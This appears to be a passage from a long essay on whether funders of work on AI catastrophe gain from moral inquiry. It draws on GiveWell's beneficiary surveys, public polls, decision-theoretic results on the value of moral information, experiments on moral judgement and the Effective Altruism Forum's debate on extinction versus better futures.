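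The last version gave people a factual assumption instead of a moral argument. The large rise suggests that many people who seem to disagree about how bad extinction would be actually disagree about how good the future will be. A funder could use forecasting to investigate the second question, without any moral inquiry.

The last column shows that people who devote themselves to existential risk judge extinction very differently from the public, at least when neither group is prompted. They were recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups, and only 28 of them answered the unprompted version, so the 86% is a rough figure. The difference matters for the entitlement argument because if people like them choose the definition of AI catastrophe, they may choose one that most of those at risk would not.

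### A survey in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has tried to base moral judgements partly on the views of the people affected. It gives each outcome a "moral weight", measured against the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Until 2019 it used the median view of its staff, who knew little about living in extreme poverty. It then paid IDinsight to survey people in Ghana and Kenya who were similar to the people its recommended charities help.

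The main study cost $474,374, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*. IDinsight began testing methods in February 2018 and interviewed about 1,820 people between May and September 2019. Stein and Li say the whole project took two years in *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* (2021).

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains the two main methods. In one, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years and asked what respondents would pay for a medicine that lowered the risk to 15 in 1,000. They would pay an average of $204 to protect a child under five, which values preventing one death at about $40,800. Doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year costs about $286, so saving a young child's life is worth about 143 times as much. In the other method, respondents chose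 between programmes for their community that saved different numbers of lives and gave cash to different numbers of families.

| | Saving a child under 5 | Saving someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's weights, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell's weights for malaria deaths, 2020 | 117 | 83 |

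GiveWell moved about halfway from its staff's weights to those implied by willingness to pay, and said that other arguments for valuing health more had also influenced it. The change had no major effect on how it divided money among charities in 2019, and GiveWell found that other plausible weights would not have changed its plans much either. IDinsight, however, says the survey pushed GiveWell to direct more money to health charities. GiveWell is better placed to know about its own decisions in 2019, though the survey may have had more influence later.

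Survey results that support what a funder already does do little to help her decide what to do now. But GiveWell (2025) says it funds few programmes aimed mainly at raising incomes, and that it would probably fund more of them if it doubled the weight it gives to consumption. A survey showing that people cared much more about income than GiveWell assumed could therefore have changed its grants.

In January 2025, GiveWell recommended a further $299,083 for a literature review and new pilot studies. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* estimates a 70% chance that a full survey will follow, and a 15% chance that such a survey would move the main weight by more than half. Together these imply about a 10% chance of a large change. That may still justify the expense, since the two grants together cost less than 0.2% of the $397 million GiveWell directed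 in 2024.

### Answers that do not fit the calculation

GiveWell had good reasons not to adopt the survey's figures outright. Only 34% of respondents could say on the first try that a 1 in 100 risk of death is greater than a 2 in 1,000 risk. IDinsight used payment answers only from the 62% who passed a simpler test, but people also gave too little weight to the size of the benefit. In a pilot, making a vaccine thirty times as effective only about doubled what they would pay. A survey about larger reductions in risk would therefore have implied a much lower value for each life.

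Another difficulty was that 38% of respondents always chose to save children's lives, even over $10 million in cash transfers. Some said life was sacred and could not be compared with money. The share was 52% in Ghana and 24% in Kenya, and it greatly affected the results. The value of a child's life estimated from the choice experiment was about $200,000 in Ghana and $14,500 in Kenya, both with very wide margins of error.

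In 2025 IDinsight tried to get better answers by giving respondents time to think, asking them to explain the questions back to the interviewer, and testing rewards for honest answers. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made answers more consistent. About a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. The persistence of this answer suggests that many people mean it.

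How a funder should treat such answers depends on which of the two arguments for asking she accepts. If she wants evidence, she can give the answers less weight when she thinks respondents misunderstood the question or hold a mistaken view. GiveWell (2020) did this, calling the extreme valuations unhelpful for allocating resources. It also worried that the survey might reflect opinions it fundamentally disagreed with. But if recipients are entitled to decide, disagreeing with them is no reason to set their answers aside.

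When GiveWell set weights for different ages in 2020, it based them 60% on a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 10% on past staff views, and 30% on a standard measure of years of life lost. That measure also stood in for the Ghana and Kenya survey, whose figures for each age were too erratic to use. This is a reasonable way to combine uncertain evidence, but it does not let recipients decide the weights.

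People surveyed about AI could refuse in the same way. Some may say that no increase in humanity's chance of survival could justify permanent rule by machines, and others that nothing could justify a greater risk of extinction. Neither answer fits a table that gives disempowerment a finite value, so the funder would have to override those people or abandon the table.

### What the public thinks about advanced AI

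Recent polls measure people's fear of AI better than they measure which outcomes people consider worst. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that such AI would seriously harm humanity if developed without proper safeguards. A majority thought developers should never build AI as capable as human experts, or should build it only after confirming they could control it and make it safe. Just under one in ten fully supported building it. Respondents could take "harm" to mean mass death, lost jobs or rule by machines, and the phrase "without proper safeguards" encourages a worried answer.

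These opinions may not last. A commentator for the magazine The Argument, discussing the magazine's own poll, said that the public was still forming its views on AI and that "nothing is stable or stagnant".

A Deliberative Poll is one way to obtain more considered views. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants briefing materials and time to discuss them, then survey them again and compare them with a control group. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* says participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Their conclusions may help regulate those systems, but the law does not address extinction or loss of human control.

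CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from another Stanford research centre, describes an earlier controlled Deliberative Poll on whether governments should use AI to resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about the three cases.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if AI development went unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

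The participants had chosen to attend an event about a book arguing that AI will kill everyone, so their opinions are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Their shift shows that a few hours of argument can change how likely a catastrophe seems. But the survey combined extinction and severe disempowerment in one question, so we can't learn from it what they think a catastrophe is. A funder choosing between preventing extinction and preventing disempowerment could not use the answer.

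None of these exercises asked a cross-section of the public to deliberate about which AI outcomes would be worst. Even a panel that deliberated on this might reach conclusions peculiar to its members. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* discusses using deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI's influence on opinion, and acknowledges that this requires assuming that another random sample would not have changed its mind very differently. A funder could test this assumption by running several panels with different briefing materials and seeing whether they agreed.

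### The power to write the question

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, show how much the form of a question can affect the answer. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

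Changing how people reason about extinction may also fail to change their priorities. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which lowered their median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants weighed extinction against healthcare and other current problems, those who had considered the city did not give extinction a significantly higher priority than the others did.

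In another experiment, with 568 people, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including the idea that an unlikely disaster may deserve priority if enough is at stake. Their priorities matched those of the untrained group. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, or that the trained group had not learned to apply the training to extinction. A funder should therefore ask people directly about the choice she faces instead of inferring their answer from their stated thresholds.

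These effects make answers less reliable, and so less valuable to someone who wants evidence. They also raise a problem for someone who thinks people are entitled to decide, because whoever words the question can influence the result and so keeps some of the power the procedure was supposed to transfer. Having people with opposing views write the questions and briefing materials together would reduce that power.

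AI catastrophe is also harder to imagine than the outcomes in the Ghana and Kenya survey. Respondents there knew about poverty and illness but still struggled to compare them, whereas nobody has lived under AI systems that humanity could never overrule. People who have lived under dictatorship or colonial rule, or in an institution, could describe losing control of their lives, but a comfortable life under capable machines might not resemble any of these.

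### People nobody can ask

If an AI catastrophe ended humanity or permanently determined its future, most of the possible loss could be to future generations, who cannot answer a survey or give consent. A funder could appoint trustees to speak for them, but the trustees would have to decide whether never being born is a loss and whether a happy life without self-government is a good one. Those are the same questions the funder hoped to settle by asking the people affected.

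GiveWell faced a smaller version of this problem when it needed a weight for preventing stillbirths. Neither the survey in Ghana and Kenya nor GiveWell's other sources covered stillbirths, so it used the donors' answers alone. When the people affected cannot speak, someone else has to judge for them, and that may be whoever is easiest to reach.

Even if the funder could ask future people, their answers might depend on what she had done. People raised under permanent AI rule might sincerely approve of it, while people raised in a self-governing society might be horrified by it. Each group would endorse the world that shaped its values, so she could not choose between the worlds by counting approvals.

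AI systems may one day have interests, and a definition of catastrophe that ignored their suffering could then be badly wrong. Today's chatbots will answer questions about what they want, but developers shape those answers through training. A company could train a model either to welcome human control or to resent it, then run a million copies, so counting each copy's answer as a vote would let the company decide the result.

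## Whether moral inquiry yields reliable information

Reading philosophy, holding debates and surveying the people at risk are worth little as ways to find an answer if they often give the wrong one. In the invented example, an inquiry into whether permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe is worth nothing to the funder if it is right 56% of the time or less. Nobody has a list of correct moral answers with which to measure how often an inquiry is right. The calculation also assumed that a perfect answer would be worth having, and some natural ways of handling moral doubt imply that it would not.

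### Judging the decision to ask

Suppose an infallible adviser offers to tell the funder, free of charge, which definition of catastrophe is right. She thinks there is a 70% chance he will say that only extinction counts, and she would then choose Intervention A, the international project. There is a 30% chance he will say that disempowerment counts too, and she would then choose Intervention B, the audits. She might judge this plan by working out its value under each definition and averaging the results:

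- If only extinction counts, A is worth 100 and B is worth 40, so the plan is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82.
- If disempowerment counts too, A is worth −50 and B is worth 60, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × 60 = −17.
- Weighted by her credences, the plan scores 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × (−17) = 52.3.

Choosing A without any advice scores 55, so on this reckoning she should send the adviser away.

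The score is low because she has applied each definition to every case, including the cases where it is false. The plan scores 82 instead of 100 under the narrow definition because her switch to audits counts as a mistake, although she would switch only after learning that the narrow definition is wrong. Scored this way, the adviser is no more useful than a lottery that picks A 70% of the time, and a lottery between two options cannot score higher than the better one.

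Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, illustrates the same problem with a dispute about risk. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or stake it on a fair coin and win a mug worth 96 if it lands heads. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. A rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows extra weight on bad outcomes. In Russell's version, Rita squares her chance of doing better, so a half chance of the mug counts as a quarter and the gamble is worth only 24. She thinks the two theories are equally likely to be right, and an oracle will tell her which one is.

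If Rita asks the oracle, she has a three-quarters chance of ending up with at least 32, including a one-quarter chance of 96. Expected utility theory values asking at 40, and the rival theory values it at 22. Both theories place a higher value on simply taking the gamble. So although they disagree about the gamble, both imply that Rita should not ask, as does any rule that follows them whenever they agree. Good's theorem does not apply to Rita, because it covers only people who are certain to maximise expected utility, and the oracle might tell her not to.

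Russell's remedy is to apply each theory only to the cases where it is true. Asking leads Rita to take the gamble, worth 48, if expected utility theory is right, and to keep the sticker, worth 32, if its rival is right. The average is 40, which is more than the value of either the gamble (36) or the sticker (32). The same method gives the AI funder 88, the figure used to calculate the value of 33 for a certain answer. The argument for this method is that a theory should not guide anyone in a situation where it is false, so its evaluation of that situation should not count.

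Russell proves that someone who thinks a free and certain moral answer is never worse than none must combine the theories case by case. Conversely, anyone who combines them this way will accept the answer. If she also thinks the answer is strictly better whenever it might change her choice, she must let every theory she takes seriously affect her choice, if only to break ties. This rules out following the theory that seems most probable and ignoring the rest. A funder who did that would consider only the cases where the definition she finds most probable is true. She would choose A in those cases whether or not she had asked, so she would never pay for an answer.

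### A conflict with factual information

Another of Russell's results makes the remedy less attractive. Rico is undecided between the same two theories and applies each only where it is true. He can keep 23 for certain or accept a gamble. If expected utility theory is right, the gamble also pays 23, so his choice depends on the case where the rival theory is right. In that case, two coin tosses settle the payment. If the first lands tails, he gets 32. If it lands heads, the second decides whether he gets 96 or nothing. The risk-weighted value of the whole gamble is 22, so he should keep his 23.

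Now suppose he may look at the first coin before choosing. The gamble is worth 32 after tails and 24 after heads, so he would take it either way. Looking would commit him to a gamble he currently thinks is slightly worse than keeping his money, so he should refuse.

A person who always values moral information and thinks risk aversion might be rational must sometimes turn down free factual information. One could stop assuming that moral information is always worth having, accept that some facts are better left unexamined while one is unsure whether risk aversion is rational, or take the conflict as a sign that neither kind of information is always valuable. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and does not choose among these responses.

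A funder who is sure of expected utility theory, and doubts only how bad each outcome would be, can value both kinds of information without contradiction. But someone who suspects that the worst futures AI might bring deserve extra weight is in Rico's position. She cannot assume that a free forecast of how an international project would behave is worth having, even if she trusts the forecasters completely.

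### Reports that make every option look worse

According to Harris, free information is safe for a person to accept, however cautiously she weighs risk, when her best option would look at least as good after every possible report as it did before. He illustrates how this condition can fail with a theory he calls Worse, which ranks her options in the same order as she does but gives each a lower value. Learning that Worse is true would not help her choose and would make her think less of every option.

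Harris proves this only for doubts about how to weigh risk, not for doubts about value, but one can still apply his condition to the invented example. Before inquiring, the funder's best option is worth 55. A certain answer leaves her with an option worth either 100 or 60, so it meets the condition. An inquiry that is 80% reliable fails it. If its answer is that disempowerment counts, her credence rises to about 63% and she switches to audits, which are then worth 52.6 to her, less than the 55 she started with. Someone who judged every plan by its worst possible result would refuse this inquiry, even though it is worth 18 on average.

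Few people are that cautious, and Harris gives a reason not to be. The same rule would stop someone from paying even one cent for perfect information about everything relevant to her decision. He calls this absurd and concludes that an acceptable theory of choice must satisfy further conditions.

He also uses negative values to qualify the claim in *Moral Uncertainty* that very high stakes make moral information very valuable. Higher stakes multiply whatever value the information has, so if it has negative value for someone, raising the stakes makes it even less attractive to them. The importance of AI is therefore an argument for moral inquiry only once the inquiry has been shown to have positive value.

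### How much depends on the scale

All the figures for the AI funder place the two definitions on a common scale. Changing the scale reduced the value of the foundation leader's answer about hens a hundredfold, and in the AI funder's case it can also reverse the default choice.

Suppose the funder keeps her credences of 0.7 and 0.3 but decides that ten times as much is at stake if disempowerment counts as catastrophe. On that definition, A is now worth −500 and B is worth 600. The expected value of A falls to −80 and that of B rises to 208, so without further inquiry she should choose audits. A certain answer would raise her expected value to 250, so it is worth 42. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the original amount is at stake on the broader definition, so that A is worth −5 and B is worth 6. Then her default is A, with an expected value of 68.5, and a certain answer is worth 3.3.

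| Stakes if disempowerment counts | Choice without inquiry | Value of a certain answer | Largest share of a fixed budget | Reliability at which an answer becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the original | A | 3.3 | 5% | 93% |
| Original | A | 33 | 37.5% | 56% |
| Ten times the original | B | 42 | 17% | 89% |

The last column matters most to anyone who doubts moral inquiry. An answer that is 80% reliable is worth 18 on the original scale and nothing on the other two, where her first choice leads by so much that only a very reliable answer could change it.

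Raising the stakes further does not strengthen the case for inquiry either. The value of a certain answer reaches 42 when the stakes under the broader definition are about 1.27 times the original, and it stays there however high they go. From that point audits are the default, so she gains from an answer only if she learns that she should move to A, which has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who thinks disempowerment would be unimaginably bad therefore has a strong reason to guard against it, but no more reason to study the question than someone who fears it moderately.

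It is hard to say which scale is right. Harris argues that no general method can assign every option an exact value, combine theories consistently and also respect our intuitions about how strong different reasons are. He still thinks people can make some comparisons. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he treats a person as less like one continuing self than like a series of selves joined by memory and character. Someone who has changed her mind can often tell whether her earlier or later self held the stronger attitude, and Harris infers that she can sometimes compare moral theories in the same way. This helps a funder who has sincerely held both definitions, but much less if she has only read about one of them.

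Russell's framework starts from each theory's ranking of the options rather than from a common scale, but the problem of comparing theories returns when inquiry is only partly informative. Most moral inquiry gives only part of an answer, such as a good reason to drop one theory out of five. Russell shows that a person who always values partial answers must combine the theories by adding up scores. Adding scores requires an exchange rate, meaning how large a gain under one definition makes up for a loss under another. Russell's theorem does not provide a way to find that rate.

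### Experts and the order of questions

Researchers can test the reliability of moral judgement without knowing the right answers by changing something that should make no difference. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman changed the order of questions. They presented pairs of moral scenarios, in one of several orders, to more than 300 professional philosophers, to academics in other fields and to people outside universities. One pair came from the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may kill one person to save five, either by switching a runaway trolley onto another track or by pushing a man in front of it.

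The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. The delay did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issues, or had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less susceptible.

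Results like these limit how reliable philosophers' answers can be. Suppose one philosopher in six would reverse her answer if the questions came in the other order. She can be right in only one of the two orders, so if the order is random, philosophers as a group can be right at most 92% of the time, even if all the others are never wrong. That would be too low to help the funder on the smallest scale in the table. True reliability could be much lower, since people can also give the same wrong answer in both orders.

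The experiments tested quick verdicts on short scenarios, and a year of careful work might produce more reliable ones. A funder can cancel out some of the error by consulting many people and varying the order in which each person sees the scenarios. But she cannot assume that expertise has already removed the error.

### Arguments that change behaviour

Moral judgements can be unstable, but one experiment suggests that moral arguments do more than give people reasons for what they already wanted to do. Schwitzgebel and two other philosophers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, assigned 1,332 students in four large classes at an American university to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The article on eating meat defended vegetarianism. Later, 43% of the students who had studied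 eating meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases costing at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards the share fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others. A later experiment by the same three philosophers also found that students bought less meat after studying the subject.

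Moral teaching can therefore change what people do, as it must to be worth funding. It is harder to tell whether the students learned something true. They read only one side of the case, and the researchers could not say whether the argument, the video or the discussion caused the change. A useful follow-up would give the same students the best reply to the article and measure how much of the change survived. If students who read the reply first ended up with different opinions from those who read it last, the order of the readings would be affecting their views, as the order of the trolley questions did.

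### Machines as moral advisers

A funder who finds human judgement this unsteady might consult AI systems, but tests from 2025 give mixed results. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder put 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A further study found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. After comparing models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, the researchers concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

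*MoReBench*, a test that Chiu and colleagues released the same year, grades a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. It contains 1,000 scenarios and over 23,000 criteria, such as whether the model notices a consideration that experts think essential. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores on MoReBench. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, which may reason better about ethics, but the result is a reason not to infer that from their progress in mathematics.

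Neither test can show that a model knows which outcomes are worst. A model can meet all of the experts' written criteria and still share their mistakes. It is easier to check whether a model's advice stays the same when the question is reworded, and a funder could do this herself for any model she planned to consult.

### A week of public debate

In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, spent a week debating almost exactly the funder's question. According to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, they debated whether reducing the chance of "our extinction" was a better use of extra effort than improving the futures in which "we" survive. They placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could explain their position in a comment.

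In *Discussion Thread*, the organiser, Tremlett (2025), added a footnote defining "our" in the statement being voted on as Earth-originating intelligent life. Under this definition, an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction if the AI survived. William Kiely objected that this completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored the footnote and agreed with the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the footnote and disagreed with the statement. He expected most AI catastrophes to leave intelligent machines behind, so he classed work to prevent such catastrophes as improving futures in which "we" survive. Another user, seeing how much he cared about AI risk, asked whether he had voted the wrong way by mistake.

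Tremlett considered changing the footnote so that a world run by machines would count as survival only if the machines' lives had moral value. Cotton-Barratt replied that this would build a moral judgement into the question, so people who do not believe in moral facts might go on disagreeing about what counted as extinction. He also asked how to classify a machine civilisation in which some small part had a little moral value.

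Tremlett (2025) invited five people to answer questions in writing for a companion event, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. Estimates of the chance of extinction this century ranged from well under 1% to about 90%. The lowest came from a forum user who counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life. The highest came from Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. He thought AI successors would probably not count as life or matter morally, and his figure assumed no enforced global moratorium. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1% to 5%. Averaging these three figures would be meaningless because they estimate different events.

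MacAskill tried to clear this up by separating human extinction from the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life. He also split the work into four aims:

- ensuring that intelligent life has any future;
- improving futures that humans control;
- improving futures that AI controls;
- making human control more likely.

These distinctions cleared up the verbal confusion and revealed a factual disagreement. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that an AI takeover would produce many conscious AIs. Colbourn doubted it, because AIs share no biology or evolutionary history with us. In Tremlett's discussion thread, users also disagreed about how much anyone can influence the distant future and about what matters morally. Some held that only suffering matters, and others that creating happy people has no value in itself. A funder therefore could not have told from the votes alone whether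 a vote reflected a definition, a forecast or a moral view. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva saw no clear benefit in settling the question, because few interventions clearly serve only one of the two aims.

Debates of this kind change some minds. The forum had already held one on AI welfare, and the *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* reports that more than 558 people voted and 53 of them moved their vote by a quarter of the scale or more at least once. The organiser had hoped for 25 and counted this as a success. The count doesn't measure whether people moved towards better answers, and few voters named a post that had changed their mind. Software faults can also distort such counts. During the 2025 debate, one user appeared to drop from 29% agreement to 14% when she had not touched her vote.

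### What one argument established

An exchange in the symposium shows more clearly what we can learn from a moral argument. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, doubted that bringing happy people into existence makes the world better. If it doesn't, extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to the people who die in it. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied with four outcomes. The numbers represent each person's welfare, and a number below zero means a life not worth living.

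| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | −2 | Never born | Never born |
| Q | 5 | Never born | 2 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 2 | 2 | Never born |
| S | 5 | −2 | 6 | Never born |

Q and R seem equally good, because each contains three people with welfare of 5, 2 and 2. R and S contain the same three people. Mogensen says that S has more total welfare than R. On his figures both add up to 9, but his argument needs only that S is at least as good as R. S is then at least as good as Q, so if Q were better than P, S would be too. But S only adds one happy person to P, which is no improvement on St Jules's view. St Jules would therefore have to say that Q is no better than P, which Mogensen finds absurd because Q avoids a miserable life and adds two decent ones.

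Mogensen became more confident that adding happy people is good, but not all his readers drew that conclusion. St Jules took the example as evidence that there is no single ranking of outcomes as better or worse overall. Lukas Gloor rejected the comparison of R with S. He argued that if the people in it already exist, their total welfare determines which is better, but that someone planning a population for an empty planet could defend either.

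Moral inquiry may be much better at finding contradictions than at resolving them. The argument showed that several attractive beliefs cannot all be true. That information is about as reliable as arithmetic, because anyone can check the steps. But the argument did not show which belief to give up, which a funder would need to know before deciding how bad extinction is.

### Learning or earlier overconfidence

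When someone changes her mind, her new view may be better supported than the old one or merely more recent. Tarsney worries that people who often change their minds were too sure to begin with. A person can check for this by looking at how often her own views have changed.

Under Skyrms's condition for learning, a person does not expect her credence to rise or fall on average. This limits how much it should wander. If she starts at credence p, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to no more than

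p × (1 − p).

Unpredictable changes in her credence are uncorrelated, so their squares add up on average to the variance of her final credence. That variance can't exceed p(1 − p), because her final credence lies between 0 and 1 and averages p.

The AI funder starts at 0.3, so her limit is 0.21. Suppose that over two years of reading she moves to 0.7, returns to 0.3 and moves to 0.7 again. Each change is 0.4, so the three squared changes add up to 0.48. One such history could be chance, but if her record on other moral questions is similar, she has been giving too much weight to whatever she read last, and she should expect less from another year of reading than her changes of mind suggest.

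Correcting overconfidence can still be useful. Suppose a colleague was 2% confident that disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, then met some serious objections and settled at 30%. She would choose the international project at either figure, but a certain answer would be worth only 2.2 to her at 2%, compared with 33 at 30%. She has therefore learned that the question deserves more of her time than she had thought. If she had never looked at the objections, she would have calculated that the question wasn't worth pursuing.

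### If there are no moral facts

Reliability here is the chance that moral inquiry points to the correct view, and moral anti-realists deny that any view is correct independently of what people care about. Gloor argued in the symposium that the interests of people who do not yet exist are partly undefined, because we could create few people or many, and they could be people who would be grateful for their lives or people who would not have minded never being born. He concluded that there is no fact about whose intuitions about population are right. If so, even an adviser who knew everything could not tell the funder how bad it would be if nobody were born after us.

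An anti-realist funder may still have something to learn about her own values. St Jules, also an anti-realist, said he was describing what he would expect to keep endorsing after idealised reflection. Reliability can then mean the chance that an inquiry points to the view a person would hold if she were well informed and thinking clearly, and the formulas work as before. People can be wrong about what that view would be. The funder might believe she values self-government for its own sake, then imagine a good life under benign machines in detail and find that she had cared only about the effects of self-government.

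This substitute fails if her conclusion would depend on what she happened to read first, and a long reflection raises the same doubt. An inquiry would then have no single view to be 80% reliable about. More study might show her that more than one conclusion is open to her, and she would then have to choose.

Anti-realism also changes how confident a person may reasonably be. If there are moral facts, disagreement among thoughtful people is a reason to be less sure what they are. An anti-realist needs to worry about such disagreement only so far as it suggests that she too would change her mind. In Tremlett's symposium, St Jules said he was close to 100% sure that creating new beings brings no benefit of its own. Another participant objected that population ethics is hard and that better minds might one day see it differently. St Jules answered that this was one of his strongest intuitions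 and that he would give up others first. In the invented example, a funder who was 99% sure that only extinction counts would gain 1.1 from learning the answer for certain, compared with 33 for one who was 70% sure.

Many questions in the debate have answers even if there are no moral facts, such as whether AI systems would be conscious, how people would fare under their rule, and whether a person's beliefs about extinction contradict one another. A funder who doubts that ethics has correct answers still has reason to fund work on these questions, because she can't use her values to decide what to do until she knows what each future would contain.

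## Whether the definition changes the choice of intervention

A clearer definition of catastrophe helps a funder only if it would lead her to support something different. Under the new definition, work she had thought helpful could turn out to be harmful, which may also give people who were never going to fund it a reason to oppose it. Or the work could still do good, but less than something else she could fund, which matters when money is short.

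The table compares five kinds of work under six definitions. One of these kinds, technical alignment, is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The entries are rough judgements based mainly on three sets of arguments. Lukas Gloor has worked out what follows from putting the prevention of suffering first. Matthew Barnett has criticised the usual case for delaying AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, opposes devoting all effort to preventing existential catastrophe.

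| What counts as catastrophe | Reducing extinction risk in general | Technical alignment | Slowing AI | Preventing concentration of power | Preventing vast suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Earth-originating intelligent life ends | Very good | Little effect | Mostly a cost | Little effect, or harmful | Little effect |
| Humans die out | Very good | Very good | Good | Little effect, or harmful | Little effect |
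| Humans permanently lose control | Good | Very good | Good | Very good | Little effect |
| The future loses most of its value | Very good | Very good | Good if people use the time well | Very good | Good |
| Vast suffering | Doubtful, perhaps harmful | Probably good | Probably good | Unclear | Very good |
| Living people die or suffer | Good | Good | Depends on the risk | Good | Little effect |
| Effect of changing the definition | Can reverse the sign | Changes the rank | Can reverse the sign | Changes the rank, sometimes the sign | Changes the rank |
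| Whose argument | Gloor | Gloor, *Beyond Existential Risk* | Barnett | *Beyond Existential Risk* | Gloor |

### Surviving into a bad future

Gloor's analysis applies to anyone who thinks preventing extreme suffering is at least a hundred, or perhaps a thousand, times as important as creating the greatest possible happiness. As far as we know, all suffering is on Earth, but there could be astronomically more if humans or their machines settled space. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance that civilisation spreads through space and fills it with misery. Lowering the second probability by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning the first future into a paradise.

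Human extinction would usually prevent space settlement, so work to prevent extinction makes both the best and the worst futures more likely. Gloor thinks this effect is modest for pandemics and nuclear war, because survivors would probably rebuild. He estimates a roughly 80 to 90% chance that such a disaster would only delay settlement, so preventing all of them would make settlement 10 to 20% more likely. Prevention would also avoid a recovery under worse values or more hostile politics, which could lead to more suffering later. He tentatively judges that this benefit is too small to offset the added chance of settlement. For people who prioritize reducing suffering, work to prevent extinction is therefore unpromising and may do harm.

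Gloor does not want anyone to make extinction more likely. Most people care deeply about humanity's survival, and he thinks people with different values achieve more by cooperating than by obstructing one another. A funder who followed his advice would spend her money elsewhere but would not campaign against vaccines. Her budget would therefore change in much the same way whether she judged an intervention harmful or just a lower priority.

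*Beyond Existential Risk* describes another way to reach the same reversal, without putting suffering first. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people may seem close to the best possible future, while a world of torment seems much worse if it is much larger. Suppose, then, that value has an upper limit near that happy world but no lower limit. Civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems, so the worst attainable future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Any chance of that future greater than one in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The paper uses this result as an objection to defending Bostrom's maxipok rule with an upper limit on value. Acting on the result would mean deciding whether humanity should survive on the basis of a probability that nobody can estimate.

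### When nobody knows whether the future will be good

A person might also doubt the value of survival because the distant future is hard to predict. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kruus points out that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts falls towards chance after about five years. Prominent arguments for preventing extinction assume that lives will be good on average for at least 100 million years. If we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, he argues, we should treat the two as equally likely. Its expected benefits and harms then cancel out, and the only value in preventing extinction is saving the people who would die in the catastrophe.

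He tests this on an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion on the world's health systems to remove 1% of this century's risk of a biological existential catastrophe. The cost of saving one year of life is

C ÷ (N × L × R).

C is the total cost, N the expected number of such catastrophes in a century, L the number of years of life that one catastrophe would destroy, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10¹⁶, counting future people. Assuming complete ignorance about the future, Kruus lowers L to 4 × 10¹¹, or fifty years for each of the eight billion people now alive. He compares the results with GiveWell's top charities, which save a year of life for about $100.

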